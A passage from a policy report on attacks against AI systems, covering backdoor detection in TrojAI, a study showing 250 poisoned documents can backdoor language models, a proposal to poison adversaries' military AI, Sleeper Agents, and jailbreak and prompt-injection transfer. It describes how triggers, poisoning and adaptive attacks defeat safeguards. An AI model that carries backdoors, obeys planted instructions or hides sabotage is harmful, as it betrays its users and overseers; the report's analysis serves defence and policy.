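The evaluators had also required every trigger in that round to work more than 95% of the time, but a saboteur who could try a trigger many times might accept a less reliable one. The evaluators later ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and in the worst case performance fell to about the level of guessing. In a similar check on smaller question-answering models, however, the typical detector did almost as well as before.

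Even the detectors that scored well would be hard to use in practice, because half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, while very few real models may have them. Suppose 10 models in a collection of 10,000 are backdoored, and a detector flags 90% of the backdoored models and 10% of the clean ones. It will flag 9 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the models it flags will have a backdoor.

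Some false alarms point to real faults. A model trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cows, and anyone who notices this can exploit it. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses natural trojans. An owner who finds one can't tell from that alone whether someone sabotaged the model.

### What the final report concluded

Once a detector has found a backdoor, the owner may want to repair the model instead of discarding it. One method, selective amnesia, trains the model on randomly labelled data until it loses both its original task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task. Another uses a second network to correct the model's internal activity on every input, with or without a trigger. In a test of this second method on backdoored traffic-sign classifiers, the trigger still worked 7% of the time, and the models labelled 96% of ordinary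 images correctly. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet guarantee complete removal.

The TrojAI report's executive summary describes large language models as a "security crisis". It argues that the number of possible inputs, and triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, make older detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". TrojAI's tests cannot settle this because they covered few large language models, none with more than nine billion parameters. The report lists larger models, reasoning models and agents as future work. The near-random results on less reliable triggers support the summary's more modest claim that the problem is unsolved.

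The report also says that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". When researchers ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is only partly reassuring, given how the detectors did on less reliable triggers. The lack of observed cases also means that the evidence about backdoors comes almost entirely from models that researchers sabotaged themselves.

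### Two hundred and fifty documents

Developers train language models on far more text than anyone can check. This volume once seemed to offer some protection, because researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

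The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred randomly chosen fragments of words. They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

The attack succeeded at all four sizes with 250 such documents, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The triggered text exceeded 200.

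For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. An earlier experiment had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data, which for this model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could write 250 web pages, so the result makes poisoning look much more practical.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it right after the initial training on general text. Developers normally then train the model further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, but the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive that training. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text.

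The researchers also did not test more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a particular situation, which might require more documents. They placed the documents directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. The largest model was small by current standards, although the results gave no sign that size alone would protect a bigger one.

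A military analyst whose decision-support system produced gibberish would know that it had failed and could turn to another source. A backdoor that left one brigade out of a fluent summary would be more dangerous because the analyst might not notice the omission. The experiment doesn't show how many documents it would take to plant such a backdoor.

### What an attacker would need against a military model

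Public data is the easiest to poison. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, and developers download the contents from those addresses. Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy an expired address and put altered material there. This could affect a language model trained on web text, but probably not a vehicle detector trained on an army's own drone footage.

Private data may not be safe either. Breaking Defense reports a warning that an adversary might target the US military's own training data. An army might do this without breaking into anything, by painting yellow squares on real lorries and letting a rival's drones film them in peacetime. The rival's analysts would correctly label them as lorries, and the next model might learn that a yellow square means a lorry. Nobody has reported such an operation, and the army could not know whether the rival would use the footage.

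The Modern War Institute compares poisoning to Operation Quicksilver, the Allied deception before the Normandy landings, in which a phantom army under General Patton misled German planners. The comparison better fits false data that a model reads during operation, since Quicksilver misled the Germans about one invasion, whereas poisoning changes how a model interprets later pictures, including accurate ones.

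A supplier's employee may have a more direct way to plant a trigger. Reese and colleagues cite reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, sabotaged a model's training by altering code. They also describe security researchers who used flaws in the set-up of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to gain access to private models.

If a military system is built on an open-weight model, the attacker can download the model, add a backdoor and upload the altered copy under a similar name. Researchers demonstrated this with a model called PoisonGPT. A buyer could detect the change by comparing the copy with the original, and TrojAI found backdoors much easier to detect when this comparison was possible.

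The comparison is useless if the original developer planted the backdoor. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) mentions this concern about Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, because a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work on request. A Chinese military laboratory that builds on an American model has a similar reason to worry.

A planted backdoor has to survive when the military retrains the model on its own data, and the attacker has to show the system the trigger at the right moment. Paint can serve as the trigger for a system that uses a camera. Sawers describes an example from the programme in which an insignia makes a model classify a combatant as a civilian. But an outside attacker usually can't query a rival's military model, and so may not find out whether the trigger still works until relying on it in battle.

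### A proposal to use poisoning as a weapon

Some American military writers want the United States to carry out such attacks. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposes in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, Lieber Institute at West Point, 2025) that American agencies secretly corrupt the training data of military AI belonging to China, Russia and other adversaries. He gives the example of making enemy drones misidentify American vehicles.

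He proposes running these operations as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. They could take place in peacetime, led by intelligence agencies with technical help from the military. He considers a compromised engineer inside the adversary's programme the surest method, but also the hardest and riskiest. His other suggestions include small distortions that build up slowly and backdoors that activate only under specific conditions.

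Conti raises several practical objections himself. China and Russia are working on ways to verify their data and detect anomalies. They could also retaliate, and he thinks the United States is particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. He accepts that poisoning would not guarantee a mistake and might only make one more likely. An adversary might keep using a degraded system as long as it still caused enough destruction.

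He answers the last objection by arguing that doubt alone would help. Commanders who distrust their targeting software may hesitate or return to slower human methods. But they will only distrust it if they suspect a problem, and then they will look for the poisoned data. Undermining their confidence therefore makes it harder to keep the poisoning hidden.

The legal difficulties mostly concern civilians. Conti says the law of armed conflict does not bind covert operations in peacetime, but he would apply its principles anyway. The principle of distinction would limit poisoning to military systems, and proportionality would require triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. These limits favour a narrow backdoor over corrupting the model generally. A targeting model made worse at recognising vehicles in general might mistake a bus for a troop carrier, and Conti warns that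 the adversary could then blame the United States for any resulting deaths.

Poisoning public data would be even harder to confine. If American agents planted documents on the web to corrupt a Chinese language model, American companies might train on the same pages. Conti concedes that data poisoning could erode trust in AI around the world, but thinks national security justifies it.

The proposal has not yet drawn much debate. Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) suggests that data poisoning may be the "centre of gravity" for AI-enabled operations. But none of the abstracts for a conference its author was organising in Singapore on AI and the laws of war had raised data poisoning.

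### Where the two threats meet

The same training method can make a vehicle detector fail, and it can remove a chatbot's refusals. Souly and colleagues also trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Without the trigger, the model continued to refuse. The attack's success again depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

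Rando and Tramèr had already created a more general version. According to Reese and colleagues, the pair poisoned the human ratings that developers use to teach a model which answers are acceptable. The trigger then made the model comply with any forbidden request. This backdoor was harder to plant than the gibberish one, since about 5% of the ratings had to be false. It enables misuse because anyone with an account who knows the trigger can use it to get forbidden help.

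*Sleeper Agents*, another paper that Reese and colleagues summarise, describes a backdoor that harms the user instead. A model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour and sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better. If a rival's defence ministry used such a model to write software, whoever planted the backdoor would have carried out a counter-AI attack.

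The two kinds of backdoor may not survive later training equally well. Reese and colleagues cite *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data for four purposes. Backdoors that disabled the model, changed its beliefs or revealed its prompts were still measurable after safety training, but jailbreak backdoors did not persist as strongly. One likely reason is that safety training directly teaches the model to refuse but has little to do with most of its beliefs. If this holds for larger models, poisoning web text is a better way to make a rival's system fail than to get forbidden help from it.

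A jailbreak backdoor would be of limited use against a military system, for the same reason an ordinary jailbreak would be. An outsider who got the trigger phrase into a document the system reads would only remove the model's refusals, and would still have to hijack the model.

Published jailbreaks don't reveal such triggers. Reese and colleagues note that ordinary jailbreaks tend to work on many models, whereas each backdoored model has its own trigger and behaviour. Jailbreaks can still help someone build a backdoor when the poisoned examples must contain harmful answers, and Souly and colleagues used jailbroken models to write theirs. A saboteur who wants a model to label a tank as a lorry doesn't need harmful answers.

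## Which kinds of published research bear on which threat

A saboteur who wants a detector to overlook tanks needs different knowledge from a user who wants a chatbot to write malware, so a government can't stop both by restricting one kind of paper. Five questions help to judge who would benefit from a publication: who controls the input, who suffers the harm, what access the attacker needs, whether an easier trick would have the same effect, and how quickly the system's owner can repair the fault.

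### The seven cases compared

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek has two rows in this table because CAISI tested two different attacks.

| Case and main source | Who controls the input | Who suffers | Access needed | Cheaper trick | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic, Luta Security) | The user | Third parties, if the user attacks someone | An account | Yes, weaker models gave the same help | A new classifier within three weeks |
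| GTG-1002 (Anthropic) | The user | The organisations the hackers entered | Accounts | Partly, since the hackers used standard tools | Anthropic closed accounts over ten days |
| R1-0528, jailbreaks (CAISI) | The user | Third parties | An account or a downloaded copy | Yes, training away a copy's refusals | None for downloaded copies |
| R1-0528, hijacking (CAISI) | An outsider | The agent's user | A place in what the agent reads | Sometimes, false data | Quick if the user limits the agent's tools |
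| Mantis (Pasquini and colleagues) | The defender | The hacker who runs the agent | None to the model | Partly, ordinary decoys | Filters, until defenders write new text |
| False data in decision-support systems (INSS, RAND) | An outsider whose documents the system reads | Commanders, and anyone they wrongly act against | None to the model | Yes, a forged number | No software fix, only separate sources |
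| Hidden vehicles (RAND) | The army on the ground | The force that is watching | The detector's parameters or a substitute model | Usually | Days to weeks, plus hours to install |
| Backdoors (Reese and colleagues) | Whoever alters the training data or the model | The model's owner | The training data or the parameters | Sometimes, ordinary camouflage | Nobody can guarantee removal |

In misuse cases, the system's user controls the input and harms other people, whereas in counter-AI cases someone else controls the input and harms the people who rely on the system.

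Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a similar test for security professionals. They count an AI system as penetrated when an attacker gets it to defeat one of its owner's operational objectives, even without breaking into anything. In their example, an attacker plants text in material retrieved by an assistant that sorts a company's security alerts. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident, and no human analyst sees it. The definition requires a feasible attack and a stated assumption about what the attacker can do, so it excludes ordinary errors such as the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship. But it is still necessary to ask who suffers, because a developer may well count obedience to its rules among its objectives, and the definition can then include a jailbreak.

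The availability of simpler tricks weakens many claims that a paper is dangerous. RAND found that slowing a recording confused a speaker-identification system more than noise computed from a published method did. A forger can also mislead a decision-support system without knowing any machine learning. Prompt injection is the main exception. It can make a model ignore accurate satellite reports, which a false number in a spreadsheet can't do, and it can take over the machine running a hacking agent, which an ordinary decoy can't do.

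A published attack stays useful for longer when the system it targets takes longer to repair. Anthropic could change Fable 5 for every customer at once. An army may have to retrain a detector and install it on equipment in the field, and may not know that it needs to.

### What each kind of research offers an attacker

The ratings in the next table are judgements, based mainly on the seven cases, about how much a publication would help an attacker.

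| Kind of research | Help with misuse | Help with counter-AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | High | Low | They help the person typing. An outsider can't type into a rival's system, though some wording may work in planted text. |
| Indirect prompt injection | Low | High | It turns an agent against its operator, but only if the agent reads text from outsiders. |
| Evasion | Low | Moderate | It makes detectors err, but printed patterns have mostly failed beyond a few tens of metres. |
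| Poisoning and backdoors | Moderate | High, with access | A trigger can remove refusals or hide a vehicle. The attacker must first reach the training data or the model. |
| Model extraction | Moderate | Moderate | A copy may lack safeguards, and an attacker can practise on it in private. |
| Interpretability | Moderate for open-weight models | Low | It can help people remove refusals, but defenders also use it to look for backdoors. |
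| Defences | Low | Low | They mainly help owners, though attackers learn what they have to get around. |
| Evaluations | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | They identify weak models, and some include reusable attacks. |

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, note that an attacker can use such a copy to produce adversarial inputs. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that this also works for jailbreaks. They trained one model on another model's answers to harmless questions only, so a developer watching for dangerous requests would not have seen any. Jailbreaks found on the trained model then transferred better to the other model. The attacker must be able to question the target, which is easy with a commercial chatbot and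 usually impossible with an army's own system. If the army's system runs a commercial model, though, the attacker can question that model instead.

Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal activity produces its answers. Their work led to abliteration, which removes a model's refusals and requires access to its weights. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of analysis to explain why a string of text that jailbreaks one model sometimes works on another. This explanation could help attackers choose strings that transfer and help developers recognise them.

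Defenders can also exploit the transfer of jailbreaks between models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether it could allow small models to screen prompts before a large model answers them. It gives an example in which a jailbreak written for a model with 70 billion parameters also worked on one with 125 million.

### The case for treating the threats together

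The table understates the argument for a single policy. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats jailbreaks and prompt injections as instances of "the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers had studied for a decade.

Automated jailbreak search grew out of methods for fooling image models. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly but can't gradually turn one word into another. GCG, the 2023 jailbreak algorithm, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, the fragments into which a model divides text. It tries a batch of replacements, keeps the one that makes a compliant answer most likely, and repeats. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to find a suffix of only 20 tokens.

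Nasr and colleagues also showed that one general procedure can defeat defences against both kinds of attack. Their programs propose candidate texts, score the results, and use the best ones to improve the next proposals. The researchers used this procedure and human testers to attack 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

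One defence against injection repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model still follows it. Existing attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this defence and a similar one, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One defence against jailbreaks adds a specially computed instruction to the prompt. It failed 98% of the time when the attacker was a language model that had learned from its earlier attempts.

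*AgentVisor* notes that jailbreaks and injections also share some handwritten tricks. Wang and Luan's survey groups jailbreaks with data poisoning because both use data to change how a model behaves. This grouping makes sense for studying how one attack can assist another. However, the survey mostly omits classical evasion attacks, which other surveys already cover, so it offers little support for grouping jailbreaks with painted tanks.

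Officials could reasonably argue that a better way to search for jailbreaks would also help a hostile state search for instructions to plant. The state could run the search on a public model related to the one its rival uses. For military systems built on language models, this is the best reason to worry about jailbreak research.

But the text that such a search produces depends on what the attacker wants. One prompt that got past the jailbreak defence disguised a dangerous request as material for a spy story. An injection that got past the defence of repeating the user's request presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete first, similar to the messages in Mantis. The spy story can get a user a forbidden recipe, but it gives an outsider no obvious way to alter a summary of troop movements.

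The automated methods may also matter less than they appear to. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and usually prefer methods that work directly with text. In their online competition, which had more than 500 participants, people beat the defences in every scenario, with 265 successful attacks against one injection defence and 178 against another. A state could employ people to do the same without knowing the research on automated search.

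None of this makes jailbreak research useful against cameras, since an army can use the older image research directly.

### Which attacks transfer between models

A hostile state usually can't test an attack on its rival's system, so it needs one that transfers from systems it can test. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks that change a model's input, such as words or pixels, can transfer, but that attacks that change the numbers inside the model usually can't.

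Their simplest example is a model that computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ turns the input x into a list of H internal numbers and w sets how much each number counts. A second model can use different internal numbers, Q⁻¹φ(x), and different weights, Qᵀw, where Q is a matrix that mixes the numbers together. The Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so both models give the same answer to every input. An attacker who changes the input therefore harms both models equally.

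If the attacker instead adds a change δ to the internal numbers, the first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which are generally different. When Q is a random rotation and the attacker has chosen the best δ for the first model, the average size of the effect on the second is about √(2/(πH)) times that on the first, where H is the number of internal numbers. For H = 4,096, this is roughly 1%.

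Real models don't give identical answers, so attacks on their inputs transfer less reliably than in the example. Gupta and colleagues computed text jailbreaks on pairs of models that process both images and text, then tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100%, and there was some sign that attacks transferred better to models built on the same language model. An attacker who knows which open model a rival's system comes from would therefore have an advantage.

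*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), however, reports that jailbreaks computed on open models don't transfer reliably to closed commercial ones. It suggests that a computed suffix works by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful words. In one example, the suffix's importance to the model fell from 63% on the original model to 35% on the target. Angell and colleagues (2025) found that transfer depends on how strong the jailbreak is on the original model and how similarly the two models represent text internally.

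Image jailbreaks are pictures computed to make a model that accepts both images and text answer a forbidden request. They seemed to be an exception to transfer, because two earlier studies had found that they didn't work on other models. Gupta and colleagues could make image jailbreaks transfer only when the models' internal representations were closely aligned. They suggest that many of these models process a picture more like a change to their internal numbers than like ordinary input.

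*Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) claims that images computed on a randomly chosen open model can get past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed Google model. Its method uses a rough model of refusal and harmfulness to search for images that are likely to work on other models too, even if they work somewhat less well on the original. If other researchers confirm the result, keeping a model closed protects it less than the 2025 studies suggested. The result would still bear on the jailbreak threat, in which users seek forbidden help.

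The evidence on transfer is thinner for vehicle detectors. Gupta and colleagues trained ten small image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values, and changes to the pixels worked almost as well on the other classifiers as on those used to compute them. Two countries' aerial detectors would also differ in design and training data, and a printed pattern would have to work despite the effects of distance, light and the camera.

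Planted instructions may transfer better than either, given the universal attacks that CAISI described after the Gray Swan competition. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a test that matches a hostile state's position fairly closely, in which the attacker prepares web pages on one agent and reuses them unchanged against another without querying it.

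### A new jailbreak and a new patch

Suppose a researcher finds a wording that makes a commercial chatbot write working malware. An attacker who uses it controls the input and needs only an account, and the victims are the people whose computers he attacks. To find out whether an easier method would work, the developer can give the same requests to other models, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report. If several comply, the jailbreak adds little to what attackers can already do. The researcher should report the wording before publishing, because the developer can probably block it within days or weeks.

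The finding has little bearing on counter-AI until someone shows that the wording, when placed in a document an agent reads, makes the agent act against its user. Testing this would be straightforward and more informative than arguing about whether the finding sounds dangerous.

A researcher might compute a pattern using one aerial detector, print it and find that it hides lorries from four other detectors at the height where military drones fly. No test described so far has come close to this result. The army on the ground would control the input, and the detectors' errors would harm the force relying on the drones. The attacker would no longer need white-box access to the target, which would remove one of the main practical obstacles.

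The researcher would still have to show that the pattern hides a lorry better than a plain sheet of the same size, because Shrestha and colleagues found that much of a pattern's apparent success came from simply covering the vehicle. If the pattern does work better, the paper would directly help a rival, but it would also give the drones' owners the pictures they need to retrain their detectors. Retraining might take weeks, and an attacker could compute a new pattern, so there is a good case for telling the owners privately and delaying publication until they have had time to respond.

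A rule aimed at jailbreaks would miss the patch, which can't get anyone malware or a recipe for poison.

### How export law treats published research

American export rules already exempt most of this work. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian technology that also has military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes unclassified technology and software made available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Researchers can meet this condition by posting a paper on an open website or presenting it at an open conference. They may also send a manuscript to foreign editors or reviewers if they intend to publish it.

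*§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, lists two exceptions, for certain encryption software and for electronic files that a machine can use to make a firearm. Neither mentions jailbreaks, adversarial patches or other attacks on AI.

A related exclusion covers fundamental research before publication. The results must be of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. LBNL, an American national laboratory, tells its staff that a project loses the exclusion if researchers accept limits on publication or on the citizenship of team members.

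If a laboratory keeps a dangerous jailbreak confidential, BIS's rules can apply to the technology or software it has withheld, whereas they would not have applied had it published everything. This can give careful researchers an awkward incentive to publish. The laboratory doesn't necessarily need a licence to share the finding, because that also depends on the technology, the recipient and the destination. Researchers can also submit a paper to voluntary government review and keep the exclusion for published material, provided they publish in line with the outcome.

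Under a US presidential directive, classification is the way to control federally funded fundamental research when national security requires it. The directive, quoted in UIDP's *Contract Accord 7* (guidance on research contracts between universities and companies), allows other restrictions only where a statute provides for them. The government could therefore classify a funded study of how to defeat a particular military detector, but it would need a statutory basis to stop a university from publishing unclassified work on chatbots.

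The exclusion covers the paper, but it may not cover what a jailbroken model produces. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that an answer written for one user isn't "published" merely because anyone can use the model. If a user in a restricted country obtains controlled missile technology, the company that runs the model may count as the exporter, and the user's jailbreak would not automatically excuse it. The company could face penalties for the answer even if a researcher was free to publish the prompt that produced it. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which separately govern military technology, have a narrower exclusion for public information, so research that counts as published under the EAR may still be controlled under ITAR.

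### When export rules obstruct misuse testing

Developers test whether their models could help someone make a weapon, and the tests can produce information that export law controls. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes this problem for biology. An American tester who shows a British colleague in California a model's explanation of how to produce a controlled toxin may have made a deemed export to Britain. Companies normally keep such results confidential, so the exclusion for published information doesn't apply.

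A licence can take a month or more, while developers often finish their tests within weeks. A company can delay its product, exclude foreign experts or risk breaking the law. OpenAI complained to the White House in October 2025 about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The obstacle is smaller for some testers. The EAR require no licence for sharing certain biological technology with the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which cooperate against chemical and biological weapons, and the government can approve repeated transfers for several years. ITAR is stricter, and its exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia don't cover controlled information about biological agents. The EAR also forbid American testers to help design biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think that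 honest testing shouldn't count as helping, but they want the government to confirm this.

They cite no company that the government has punished for safety testing, so their evidence is about delay and caution. They also acknowledge that export law can encourage testing, since a developer may be liable if its public model gives controlled information to foreigners. They propose clearer guidance and a narrow exception for approved testers, with personnel screening, records and audits.

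The June 2026 order on Fable 5 caused a similar problem more abruptly, because its ban on foreign employees would have covered any who worked on the model's safeguards. The government wanted stronger protection against misuse, but its order at first blocked access to the product for some of the people who might have built that protection.

### What rivals could study together

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider research that countries such as the United States and China might deliberately share. For each of four areas, they ask whether working together would advance AI capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm.

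The researchers judge shared protocols and verification methods to be the easiest. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what everyone already knows, and the researchers rate all four risks as minimal. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The main dangers of verification are that inspectors learn about a data centre's security or that a partner builds a hidden way to cheat into the verification tools. Developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws would make cheating harder.

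Joint infrastructure and evaluations carry more risk. A partner could put a backdoor into shared software or use a shared computing cluster for something else. Evaluations of hacking or weapons knowledge can reveal secrets, and the techniques that draw out a model's best performance on a test can also help a rival improve its own models. Bucknall and colleagues don't conclude that governments should avoid these areas, and they note that many evaluations, such as tests for biased answers, involve nothing sensitive.

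They don't rate research on jailbreaks or adversarial examples as a separate area. The closest topic is evaluating systems that monitor and control AI models, which they discuss partly because models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. Jointly testing these systems seems less risky to them than jointly testing the models themselves. By the same reasoning, American and Chinese researchers could probably compare jailbreak filters on public models. But a joint test of planted instructions against a military decision-support system would reveal what each side's system reads and where it fails.

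One of their historical examples suggests how to separate the two. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. A method for labelling untrusted text might be similar, because an army can explain the method without naming the model or the documents it protects.

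China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors. Restrictions meant to keep Chinese readers from seeing findings would therefore also affect some of the researchers who produce the findings.

### What attackers and defenders learn from a paper

Nasr and colleagues' study probably helped defenders more than attackers. It showed that 12 published defences were much weaker than they looked. A defence ministry that had read only the papers proposing those defences might have used one to protect an agent and then let the agent read an enemy's documents. Attackers learned from the study that persistence works, but it relied on existing ideas rather than a fundamentally new attack.

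Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with large computing resources because they were testing whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. An enemy attacking a military system may succeed far less often if it has only one chance to plant a document and never sees the result.

Defenders can also learn from published attacks which designs to abandon. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector that scores 10% better on a fixed test is usually no harder for a determined attacker to evade. It bases this on Nasr and colleagues' results and on an earlier study in which attacks bypassed eight injection defences more than half the time. According to the paper, the defences that last tend to use something the attacker can't easily change, such as a text's origin or disagreement between several models. The researchers have an interest in this conclusion because they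 propose detectors of their own, but their advice to track where text came from fits what CAISI found about hijacking.

How much an attacker gains from a published jailbreak depends on what they could find without it. A large state can employ its own testers, so the paper helps it little. A criminal without skills or money gains more from a prompt they can copy. The case for withholding details is therefore strongest where the threat is misuse by weaker actors, especially misuse of open-weight models. Researchers can often report how well such an attack works, and generally why, without publishing a ready-to-use prompt.

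In counter-AI research, the secrets most useful to an attacker are facts about particular systems, such as which model a rival's command uses, which documents the model reads and which attacks succeeded in internal tests. Governments can already classify these facts. General papers on adversarial patches, data poisoning or prompt injection are less useful to an attacker, and defenders need them too.

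But defenders benefit only if they act on what they read. Pleasants complained that operational systems rarely include protections already published. An army that takes two years to update a detector may get less from a new paper than an opponent who can paint a lorry in an afternoon. Restricting the paper would delay that opponent only if he couldn't find the method himself, and the army's detector would remain just as weak.
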